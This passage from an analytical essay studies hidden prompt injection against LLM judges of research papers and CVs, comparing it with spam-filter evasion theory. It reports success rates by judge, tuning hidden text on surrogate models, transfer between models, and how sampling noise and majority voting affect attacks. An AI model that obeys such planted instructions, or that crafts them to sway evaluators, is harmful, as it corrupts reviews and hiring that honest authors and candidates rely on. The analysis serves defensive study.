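Their stronger evidence is that repetition didn't help. Three copies of a general request for praise gave an average rating of 7.29, and nine copies gave 7.25. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model either accepts or rejects such a text as a whole. In Li and colleagues' benchmark of 12 models, one copy raised 50.6% of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had rated below 8 to at least 8, and nine copies raised 45.6%. The spammer in the 2004 model benefited from adding different words, and a filter that records only whether a word occurs would ignore copies too.

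The benchmark also counts how many of the papers below 8 gained any points. For the NeurIPS papers, which judges could score with any whole number from 1 to 10, the table compares the share that gained points with the share that reached 8. The last column is the share that reached 8 divided by the share that gained points.

| Judge | Score rose (%) | Score reached 8 (%) | Of the papers that rose, share that reached 8 (%) |
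|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4 | 94.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1 | 68.6 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 78.4 | 68.2 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 63.3 | 81 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2 | 8.0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

A paper that gained anything usually gained enough to pass with the first four judges, but almost never with the last three. Bunching at 7 could explain part of this, because those papers need only one more point and the lenient judges probably had many of them. It is a less likely explanation for Gemini 3 Flash, which raised all of its roughly 80 low-rated ICLR 2023 papers to at least 8 when the hidden text demanded the top score. A different wording raised only 32% of the same papers. In the override model, *h* therefore depends on the wording as well as the judge.

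### Documents with no research in them

Sahoo and colleagues included blank conference templates among their test documents. A blank template contains formatting advice and no research, so it should fall as far below the acceptance threshold as a document can. A fixed addition that flips only borderline papers should therefore never get a template accepted.

They report no separate acceptance rates for the templates, and the overall rates don't answer the question because templates made up only 15% of the open models' documents. Mistral Small could have rejected nearly all of them and still shown its 86-point rise in acceptance.

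Results for one template are reported both with and without hidden text. Mistral Small rejected the clean version and gave the version with hidden text 35 out of 35. A rejection meant a score of 15 or less, so the template gained at least 20 points, while the same text raised Mistral Small's scores by about 14 points on average. The worse document seems to have gained more than usual, as the override model predicts. The 35-point ceiling may again be part of the reason, since a paper that started at 20 could gain at most 15.

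Given the same template, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead identified the document as a formatting guide and returned no scores, which Sahoo and colleagues counted as a failed attack. A judge can therefore look resistant because it does not score documents that aren't papers.

Odd inputs can confuse judges without any attack. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama 2 70B misjudged many dummy answers, which included a bare "Yes" and a copy of the question. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) warns that empty inputs may expose a fault in how the surrounding software handles them, which would be weak evidence of how the judge treats ordinary text. Mistral Small's clean rejection addresses this concern for one template, but each of the other templates needs its own clean result.

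A template also differs from a very bad paper because it gives the judge almost nothing to weigh against the hidden text, while a bad paper contains errors that the judge could hold against it. Even a complete set of template results would therefore leave some doubt about papers with fatal flaws.

### Instructions and descriptions in CVs

The closest test of the two models comes from hiring. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two kinds of added text in CVs that an LLM ranks. One kind instructs the model, and the other only describes the candidate favourably. Some pools mixed stronger and weaker candidates, with these success rates:

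| Judge | Added text | Stronger candidates (%) | Weaker candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Description | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Description | 13.6 | 6.8 |

Descriptions worked less often for weaker candidates with both judges, as the additive model predicts. Instructions worked more often for weaker candidates with DeepSeek, and nearly as often with GPT-4o-mini. On DeepSeek, the two kinds of text worked about equally often when all the candidates were equally good (about 86% and 85% of the time), and differed only when the text had to overcome a gap in quality.

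*ResumeShield* (2026) summarises other experiments that support the same conclusion for descriptions. In them, self-promoting text improved a candidate's rank when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it.

The CV study measures ranks, so it doesn't show how many rejections became acceptances. Weaker candidates also have more room to move up. With DeepSeek, instructions raised them by 6.5 places on average, compared with 2.0 for stronger candidates, and descriptions raised them by 3.0 places, compared with 1.5. Extra room should help both kinds of text, yet descriptions succeeded less often for weaker candidates, so the contrast between instructions and descriptions is hard to explain as an effect of the ranking scale.

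### Rewritten abstracts and clear rejections

Gal and co-authors found that rewriting a paper's abstract worked more often when the AI reviewer had first given the paper a low rating. It succeeded with more than half of the papers first rated below 4 out of 10, but with fewer than 30% of those rated from 4 up to 7. The average rise among successes was at least 1.25 points in the lower group and about 0.75 in the upper one. This looks like the opposite of the pattern for descriptions in a CV, even though a rewritten abstract also contains no instruction.

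Some of this could be regression to the mean. A paper that gets unusually harsh reviews the first time will tend to get milder ones the next time, even if nobody changes it. Sorting papers by their first ratings puts such papers in the bottom group, where a later rise in ratings can be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

The effect is probably small here because each rating averages eight reviews. Gal and co-authors give an invented example in which the eight ratings range from 3 to 5. With that much variation, the average would typically be off by about a quarter of a point, much less than the rise of 1.25. The small size of the groups is a bigger worry, because Gal and co-authors also divided the papers by whether a human or an AI wrote them, and the smallest of the four resulting groups has only about 12 samples.

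More importantly, these results measure rises in score, not flipped verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts papers at 6. A paper at 3.5 that gains 1.25 is still rejected at 4.75, while one at 5.5 that gains only 0.75 is accepted at 6.25. A bad paper's score can therefore be easier to raise even though its verdict is harder to flip. Some individual reviews did rise from 3 to 6, but the average rise is too small to get most clear rejects accepted.

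### Where the prediction fails, and how to test it

The gap prediction probably fails when the hidden text is an instruction and the judge tends to follow it, as DeepSeek-Chat, the Gemini Flash models, GPT-4o-mini and probably Mistral Small do. With these judges, a bad paper seems to need no more hidden text than a borderline one.

A worse paper may still be harder to push through when the judge usually ignores commands, as GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do. Text that sways these judges has so far tended to raise scores by a limited amount, which would help borderline papers most. The same may be true of judges that obey commands when the author only adds praise or rewrites the abstract. The evidence for this second group is thinner because few experiments have combined a strict judge, a range of bad papers and text that works on that judge.

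A decisive experiment would start with papers whose gaps are known and vary widely. Researchers could plant errors of increasing severity in a set of papers to make 200 versions, then have a strict judge review each version 20 times without hidden text. They would use ten of those reviews to sort the versions by gap and the other ten as the baseline, so that regression to the mean doesn't distort the comparison. Counting acceptances instead of points would keep the ceiling from hiding the effect.

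The researchers would then add neutral text, a favourable description or an instruction to each version, in a short and a long form, and collect ten reviews of each. If the judge adds up evidence, the instruction should work less often as the gap grows, and the long form should work on worse papers than the short form does. If the judge obeys or ignores the instruction as a whole, the success rate among papers it would have rejected should stay the same as the gap grows. With the invented figures in the first table, 100 reviews of papers with a 1% chance of acceptance when clean would produce about 80 acceptances under the override model and 9 under the additive one.

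The whole test needs 16,000 reviews, which would cost roughly $700 at about 4.5 cents each, based on Zhou and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5.

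## How much the attacker must know about the judge

In the 2004 game, the attacker knows every weight in the filter and can compute the lowest-cost disguise without sending any test messages. A year later, Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who doesn't know the weights but can send trial messages to the filter and see which ones it blocks. An author who hides text in a paper is usually in a worse position than either attacker, because the author doesn't know the judge's model, instructions or threshold and can't test the text on the real judge.

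### Learning from verdicts

The attacker starts with one blocked message and one passing message, and each query reveals only whether the filter blocks a particular message. The attacker tries to find a passing message whose cost is as close as possible to the minimal adversarial cost.

Lowd and Meek call this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A type of classifier is "ACRE learnable" if some method always finds a lowest-cost passing message with a reasonable number of queries, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the classifier's description and the two starting messages. If the method only guarantees a cost within *k* times the minimum, the classifier is "ACRE *k*-learnable". The attacker only needs to learn enough of the decision rule to find a low-cost message that passes.

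Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a filter passes exactly two messages, and the attacker has one but would prefer the other. The filter blocks everything else, so a blocked query doesn't show whether the attacker is getting closer, and the attacker can only guess. With 30 possible words, there are about a billion messages to try.

### Features that vary continuously

When the features of a linear filter can take any value, Lowd and Meek find the weights as follows.

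1. Start from the blocked message and change one feature at a time to match the passing one. At some point the verdict changes, and the feature responsible must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message only just passes, then move it one unit further to the passing side. The message is now about one unit from the threshold, measured in that feature's weight.
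3. Change each other feature until the verdict flips. A feature that has to move four units to cover the same distance has a quarter of the weight.
4. Return to the preferred message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the message passes.

Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.25 and costs 1 per unit to change, and another has a weight of 2 and costs 10 per unit. If the attacker's preferred message scores 3 above the threshold, the attacker can reach the threshold by changing the first feature by 12 units, at a cost of 12, or the second by 1.5 units, at a cost of 15. The attacker changes the first, although its weight is much smaller.

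The measurements are approximate, so the attacker may choose a feature slightly worse than the best one. Lowd and Meek prove that the final cost is still within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any positive ε the attacker chooses. Halving ε adds about one query to each search.

### Words that are present or absent

A word is either in an email or not, so the attacker can't change it gradually. To learn whether a word has any effect, the attacker needs a message so close to the threshold that this word alone changes the verdict. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether such a message exists is NP-complete, so it is as hard in general as the spammer's knapsack problem. The difficulty comes from words with tiny weights, which change the verdict only if the other words' weights can add up to almost exactly the threshold. Finding such a combination is the subset sum problem, which is known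 to be hard.

The attacker can avoid this problem, because a word that almost never matters doesn't help disguise a message. When every change costs the same, Lowd and Meek start from the passing message and list how it differs from the preferred one. They then remove any change that isn't needed, and replace any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. They stop when they can do neither.

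In an invented example, the gap is 2.0 and the starting disguise uses four words that lower the score by 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 2.1, so the message passes, but it would fail if any of the four were removed. The attacker tries swaps and finds a word that lowers the score by 1.1, which can replace the 0.5 and the 0.4. That leaves three words with a total of 2.3. Another word, at 1.6, can then replace the 0.7 and the remaining 0.5, which leaves two words. No single word closes the gap. The attacker never sees these numbers, only whether each version passes.

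This procedure ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the best disguise has *m* words and the attacker has stopped with more than 2*m*. At least one word in the best disguise must close 1/*m* of the gap or more. The attacker needs every remaining word, so any 2*m* of them together close less than the whole gap. If those 2*m* words are split into *m* pairs, at least one pair closes less than 1/*m* of the gap. The attacker could have swapped that pair for the word from the best disguise, and so would not have stopped. The full proof also covers words that appear in both disguises. The factor-of-two guarantee holds only if all changes cost the same.

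### The test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tried this method on naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters trained on their 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could choose words from only one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random words. They defined the attacker's cost as the number of words added or disguised, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

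| Filter | Words available | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

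At least half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. But 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs failed at the first step, because no permitted single-word change altered the verdict. The table excludes those runs. Lowd and Meek think a real attacker could avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

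The minimum in the fourth column seems to be the fewest words possible with the same word list, since the short lists needed more words yet came closer to the minimum. Against naive Bayes, the short lists cut the number of queries by over 90% but added 8 to 11 words to the disguise. An attacker who can tolerate a slightly worse message therefore needs far fewer queries.

The companion paper on good word attacks shows the same trade-off more clearly. Its attacker wants a single list of words, reusable on any message, that gets half of all blocked spam through. The earlier figures of 112 and 149 words were for an attacker who sent no queries. With queries, the attacker can first make a message that the filter only just blocks, then add dictionary words one at a time. Any word that gets the message through must be a good word. A longer search also ranks the good words by strength.

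| Method | Naive Bayes: words | Queries | Maximum entropy: words | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Use the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Search for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Against naive Bayes, the first 3,083 queries remove 53 words from the list, or about 58 queries per word. The next 58,899 remove only 30 more, or almost 2,000 queries per word. Lowd and Meek say that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

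An attacker who sends no queries still benefits from knowing the type of filter, because the best word list depends on it. With a list based on Reuters news articles, the attacker needed 112 words to get past naive Bayes but 735 to get past maximum entropy. With a list based on Usenet discussions, the attacker needed 257 and 149.

### Classifiers with curved boundaries

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the results to classifiers whose blocked inputs or passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These classifiers include linear filters, which have a flat boundary, and some systems that flag anything too far from normal behaviour.

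When the blocked set is convex, the attacker searches over cost. With additive costs, all the inputs that cost no more than some amount *C* form a diamond around the preferred input, and each corner of the diamond changes just one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity means that it blocks everything inside too, so an evasion must cost more than *C*. If any corner passes, the attacker has an evasion that costs *C*. With *D* features there are 2*D* corners to test, and each round narrows the range of possible minimum costs. The number of rounds is

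*L* = log₂ [log(*C*⁻ / *C*⁺) / log(1 + ε)], rounded up

where *C*⁻ is the cost of the passing input the attacker starts with and *C*⁺ is a cost known to be too low. If these are 100 and 1 and the attacker accepts a result 10% above the minimum, *L* is 6. With 1,000 features, the search needs at most 12,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version for long searches, and prove that in the worst case no method can succeed with fewer queries than the larger of *D* and *L*.

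If the passing set is the convex one, the minimum-cost evasion need not be at a corner. The attacker then samples points at random, and the number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of *D*, the number of features. With 1,000 features, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ queries, so an attack with a polynomial query count can still be impractical.

The attacker doesn't need to map the boundary in either case. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, the longer version of the work, explains that the number of queries needed to learn a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with *D*, but the number needed to find a low-cost evasion does not.

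These guarantees assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of them, and that the classifier is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input. They also depend on the shape of the decision boundary, and nobody has shown that an LLM judge has a suitable one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues suspect in their position paper *Classifier Evasion* that near-optimal evasion is impossible in general when the passing inputs lie in separate regions, unless the attacker can exploit the classifier's structure.

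Some evidence counts against a simple boundary. Zhou and colleagues found that a hidden text recommending acceptance raised GPT-5's average rating by 0.82 points. A longer hidden text that put a blunt command before the same recommendation raised it by only 0.20. In a linear filter, a word changes the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. Here, the command seems to have made GPT-5 give less weight to the rest of the hidden text.

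### Trial runs on a language model

An author usually can't query a reviewer's LLM judge, because the author submits the paper only once and can't see the reviewer's chat with the model. But the reviewer is probably using a commercial model that anyone can pay to use, so the author can test the hidden text beforehand on a surrogate judge, which is either the same model or a different one.

The theory already included surrogate models. *Classifier Evasion* describes an attacker who collects data like the defender's, trains a similar classifier and studies it offline, but it leaves open how much this would reveal about the defender's classifier. An author hiding text in a submission doesn't have to train anything, because they can test the text on an existing LLM. The conference can't see these tests, whereas sending thousands of test emails to a real filter could arouse suspicion.

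In one attack, Zhou and colleagues had a model rewrite the hidden text up to three times. The results show what a few practice attempts can achieve. The table gives the average ratings after each rewrite, starting from a ready-made command that had little effect on two of the three judges.

| Judge | No hidden text | Ready-made text | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
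| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 6.92 | 9.18 | 9.68 | 9.75 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 7.73 | 9.73 | 9.89 | 9.94 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.78 | 6.21 | 6.46 | 6.76 |

The first rewrite produced 80% of the total gain with Gemini and 90% with DeepSeek. GPT-5's rating rose slowly in every round. Some of that rise may be luck, because each figure is the best rating so far.

A GPT-5 review costs about 4.5 cents, so three rounds cost about 14 cents, plus a little for the rewriting. At that price, the 261,000 queries of the spam test would cost almost $12,000.

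### Three queries and 261,000

Lowd and Meek count the queries needed to find an evasion at close to the lowest possible cost, while an author who hides text can stop at the first evasion that works, whatever its cost. The numbers therefore don't show that an LLM judge is 87,000 times easier to evade than a spam filter.

With the filter that passes only two messages, an attacker may need a billion queries to find the one with the lower evasion cost, but needs none if either message will do.

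Spammers who need only some of their messages to get through don't need many queries either. The list of 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes without any test queries. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' benchmark of 12 models, one fixed instruction, not tuned to the judge, raised most of the papers that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had rated low to a score of 8 or more. The spam filter and the LLM judge look much more alike when compared on attacks that need no queries or tuning.

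An LLM judge also returns more information per query than a spam filter. The filter gives one of two answers, while the judge gives a score and explains it. Nelson and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion* that if a linear filter with *D* features revealed its score, *D* + 1 queries would be enough to calculate every weight. An LLM judge isn't linear, so this result doesn't apply, but a review that names a paper's weaknesses gives the rewriting model far more information than "blocked" does.

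A fair comparison would count the trials needed for the first verdict flip. If each new hidden text had the same independent chance *s* of flipping the verdict, the average number of trials would be 1/*s*, or 1.4 trials when *s* is 70% and 50 when it is 2%. The figure of 50 is probably too low for a judge trained to ignore commands, since similar texts would tend to fail together. Zhou and colleagues report average ratings after each round, not the round in which each verdict flipped, so their results don't show how many trials the first flip took.

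### Rehearsing on the wrong judge

The attacker may guess the wrong model, so Zhou and colleagues also tested the best hidden text developed on each judge on the other two. The table adds the best of the four ready-made texts for comparison. Ratings in bold are for the judge on which the text was developed.

| Real judge | No hidden text | Best ready-made text | Developed on Gemini | Developed on DeepSeek | Developed on GPT-5 |
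|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | **10.00** | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 9.84 | **10.00** | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.77 | 5.88 | **7.96** |

On a judge the text had not been tried on before, the gain ranged from 0.15 points (DeepSeek's text on GPT-5) to 2.78 (Gemini's text on DeepSeek). Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers, and it usually does. But in five of the six cases, a ready-made text suited to the real judge would have done at least as well. The exception, GPT-5's text on Gemini, was better by only 0.18 points.

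Rehearsal is more useful when the author doesn't know which model will be the judge. The ready-made text that worked best on Gemini and DeepSeek had little effect on GPT-5, so its average gain over the three judges was 1.64 points. The text developed on GPT-5 worked on all three and gained an average of 2.35 points. The text developed on DeepSeek gained an average of 1.63, no better than the ready-made text.

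GPT-5's text had the higher average in Zhou and colleagues' figures, although they say Gemini's transferred most broadly. But GPT-5's text also had the easier test, since the two unfamiliar judges it faced were the weaker ones. The two texts did about equally well on DeepSeek, the only judge new to both.

The safest reading is that an attacker should test hidden text on a judge that is hard to fool. Experiments on AI agents that browse the web suggest the same. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. Some of the difference must come from the target models, because a text developed on the strongest model can only be transferred to weaker ones.

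With its own text, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 7.96, compared with 6.99 when a model refined the text separately for each paper. Zhou and colleagues seem to have picked one especially good text and used it on all 100 papers. If so, a hidden text can be reused like a list of good words, and an author can benefit from a text that someone else found.

The surrogate can also be much smaller than the real judge. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes work in which short phrases found on small open models raised the scores given by large ones. For judges that look at figures, *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* found that images altered to suit one model also raised the scores from others that the attacker had never accessed. Switching to a judge that reads pages as pictures would therefore remove white text but not the problem of transfer.

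### Access to the evaluation criteria

An author might know which model a reviewer uses but not what the reviewer has told it to look for. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a test system that separates attackers by this kind of knowledge. Some have no access to the evaluation criteria and rely on ready-made tricks. Others have the evaluation prompt and the scoring rules, and they search for an input that scores as high as possible. The judges in these tests assess text such as translations and summaries, not research papers.

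In the translation test, the strongest of the 15 attacks on all four judges was a fixed template that combined several simple tricks, not one of the attacks that relied on more knowledge of the judge. It raised the score, corrected for real changes in quality, in 94.55% of cases. When the judges compared the attacked answer with a good reference answer, they failed to choose the reference 51.06% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judges saw each pair in both orders, and a judge that always picked the first answer would fail half the time without any attack.

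The experiment suggests that a simple trick suited to how language models read can beat a complicated search with more information. Al Masoud and colleagues report a similar finding from another study, in which a basic injection beat a complex one on every model. The experiment doesn't show that the criteria are useless to an attacker, though. The fixed templates were already adapted to the task and the form of judging, and all the searches had limited budgets. Three of the seven search methods also used only the judge's feedback, so the two groups don't differ only in access to the criteria.

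In the same survey, attacks that changed the judge's instructions did better than attacks in the submitted text by 15 percentage points on average. In the notation used earlier, this is the advantage of editing *C* over editing *X*. It is a rough upper limit on what an author could gain from only reading *C*.

### When knowledge still matters

The judge's instructions can change which attack works, even when the model stays the same. RobustJudge tested three ready-made attacks with three widely used sets of instructions for comparing two translations. The table shows how often two of the models failed to choose the better answer.

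| Model | Instructions | Attack 1 (%) | Attack 2 (%) | Attack 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Vanilla | 37.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 96.3 | 1.7 | 87.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Google Vertex | 49.2 | 33.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vanilla | 6.7 | 25.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Google Vertex | 73.3 | 0.0 | 55.0 |

With the Arena-Hard instructions, the first attack succeeded against Mistral nearly every time, while the second almost always failed. Against Llama, the first attack never worked with those instructions but worked 73% of the time with Google's. Testing an attack on the right model with the wrong instructions could therefore badly mislead the attacker. These are small, old models, and nobody has published a similar table for paper review with the models of late 2026.

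Transfer can fail altogether when a company has built its own system around a model. Li and colleagues tried six of the RobustJudge attacks on PAI-Judge, an Alibaba evaluation service whose model, instructions and defences are secret, and the score hardly moved. A search guided by the service's own scores didn't produce a stable rise either. The scores changed much only when they also added long stretches of irrelevant text, and then they jumped up and down as the text got longer. On one version of the service, the overall score for the same flawed answer ranged from about 1 to about 8. This was a single example, but in it the attacker needed to query the real judge. The line searches of 2005 would also be unreliable here, because they depend on the verdict changing only once as a feature increases.

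Rehearsing white text on a surrogate that reads the text layer is also useless if the real judge reads only page images.

Hidden text can push the ratings of a judge like DeepSeek almost to 10, so an author doesn't need to know its threshold. The threshold matters more with GPT-5, whose ratings average 6.97 with the best ready-made text. At that average, many papers would pass if the judge accepts a 6, but few would if it requires an 8.

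An invented example shows how much knowing the model could help an author. Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to use any of three judges. Text A flips the verdict 90% of the time on the first two and 5% on the third, while text B flips it 40% of the time on the first two and 50% on the third. An author who doesn't know the judge does best with text A, which works about 62% of the time on average. An author who does know it can switch to text B for the third judge, which raises the average to about 77%. With the earlier values of 100 for an acceptance, 1 for preparation and 500 for the penalty, the break-even chance of discovery rises from about 12% to 15%.

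## Whether an LLM judge has a fixed decision rule

Lowd and Meek define a classifier as a function that gives each input one of two verdicts. A spam filter fits this definition, because the same email gets the same verdict every time until someone retrains the filter. But an LLM judge may accept a paper in one run and reject the identical file in the next. Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper left open when their methods would work against a noisy classifier, and whether an attacker's knowledge would still be useful after the classifier changed.

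An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same document for four reasons. The model samples its words at random, the operator may reword the instructions, the company may update the model, and the software and people around the model may handle the file or the answer differently.

### Random sampling

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one. When a setting called temperature is 0, the model picks the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often. Output from commercial services can vary a little even at 0 because of how their servers group requests and round numbers.

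Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better, repeating this 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the model's own majority verdict, but the rate varied widely between questions. One model never changed its verdict on 8 questions, and the other never changed its verdict on 10. Each model also had 8 questions on which more than 20% of runs disagreed with the majority. Verdicts on clearly weak papers probably vary less, because Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality. The order of the two answers also changed between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from the order rather than sampling.

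Other tests also found that judges' verdicts vary a lot between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, the most consistent judge gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. According to earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), judges repeat their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

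Temperature seems to matter much less once a hidden text works well. Zhou and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Chat 50 papers with hidden text at four temperatures from 0 to 0.9. The average rating was 10 at temperature 0 and at least 9.88 at the other three, compared with about 7 without hidden text. The attack doesn't depend on lucky sampling, but this is only one judge, and its scores are so close to the top of the scale that they have little room to vary. Temperature could still matter for GPT-5, whose attacked scores lie closer to a plausible threshold.

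Temperature also has little effect on how lenient or strict a judge is on average. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for 11 judges of student essays, and no judge's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a measure of contradictory judgments hardly changed for two models between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. For the smaller model, it stayed near 0.13 on easy comparisons and 0.38 on hard ones, so difficulty mattered far more than temperature.

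### New instructions and new versions

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict even if the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote a second version of the prompt and tried it on ten questions with both models, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%). The effect can be larger for attacked documents. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a finding that the choice of prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

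The author doesn't know which instructions the reviewer will use, and this uncertainty is different from sampling randomness. With fixed instructions, the judge may be quite predictable. Running the judge several times averages out the sampling randomness but not the effect of the instructions.

Model updates can move the whole scale. Sunkavalli had successive versions of several models score the same 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000.

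| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a judge of papers became stricter by the same proportion as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, it would lower every rating by about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, slightly more than the best ready-made hidden text raised GPT-5's average. The change to Nova 2 Lite would raise ratings by nearly as much without any hidden text.

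These versions were announced and had different names, so an operator who pays for direct access can usually choose between them. Companies may also change a model without saying so, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that their results for commercial models are a snapshot for this reason. Sunkavalli checked for silent changes by having every judge score the same 12 essays three times during the study. The checks found only one problem, which was that the provider had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 4. The study was too short to show how often silent changes happen in the months between a paper's submission and its review.

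### The cost of a chosen flip probability

If verdicts are random, an author can't ask for the cheapest version that passes, because almost any version might pass once. The author can ask for the cheapest version that passes often enough. Let *A*(*x*) be the probability that the judge accepts document *x*, and let τ be the probability the author wants. Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost then becomes:

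MAC(τ) = min *a*(*x*), over all *x* with *A*(*x*) ≥ τ

If the judge would almost never accept a paper without the alteration, *A*(*x*) is the flip probability. The original definition is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

A hypothetical spam filter shows how noise affects the attacker's choice. A message scores 2 points above the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across runs. Each added word lowers the score by 1 and costs the attacker 8, and a message that passes is worth 100 to the attacker.

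| Words added | Chance of passing | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8 |
| 2 | 50% | 34 |
| 3 | 84% | 60 |
| 4 | 98% | 66 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 60 |

Without noise, the spammer would need only two words and would gain 84. Noise raises the best choice to four words and lowers the gain to 66. The two extra words are a safety margin, which the 2004 model gives no reason to expect.

An author who hides text can get the safety margin with almost no extra effort, since a stronger text is no harder to copy than a weaker one. MAC(τ) is therefore nearly flat up to the highest flip probability that any available text can reach on a given judge. Above that level, no amount of hidden text is enough, so the author's success depends less on effort than on whether any text can reach the desired probability.

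### Several runs of one judge

An operator can reduce the noise by running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict. If each run flips independently with probability *p*, the majority flips with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three runs flip, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Their sum is about 0.78 (0.343 + 0.441) for *p* = 0.7 and about 0.22 (0.027 + 0.189) for *p* = 0.3.

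| Flip probability in one run | Majority of 3 runs | Majority of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |

Voting therefore protects a judge that usually resists the hidden text and makes matters worse for one that usually follows it.

The real effect is probably smaller in both directions, because runs of one model on one text aren't independent, as the formula assumes. They share the same model, instructions and document, so whatever leads the judge to follow or ignore the hidden text in one run is also present in the others. Suppose that a judge's average flip rate across 100 papers is 70%. If each paper's verdict has a 70% chance of flipping in every run, a majority vote of three runs flips about 78 verdicts. If 70 verdicts always flip and 30 never do, the vote flips exactly 70, and the extra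 runs make no difference. Yagubyan found many questions on which the verdict never changed, which suggests that real judges fall somewhere between these two cases.

Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. Repetition is therefore a good way to find a model's usual answer, but hidden text may have changed that answer. Sunkavalli found the same limit with ordinary scoring errors, which repeated runs made more stable but not smaller.

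### Panels of different models

A panel of different models ought to do better, because a text that works on one may fail on another. How much better depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

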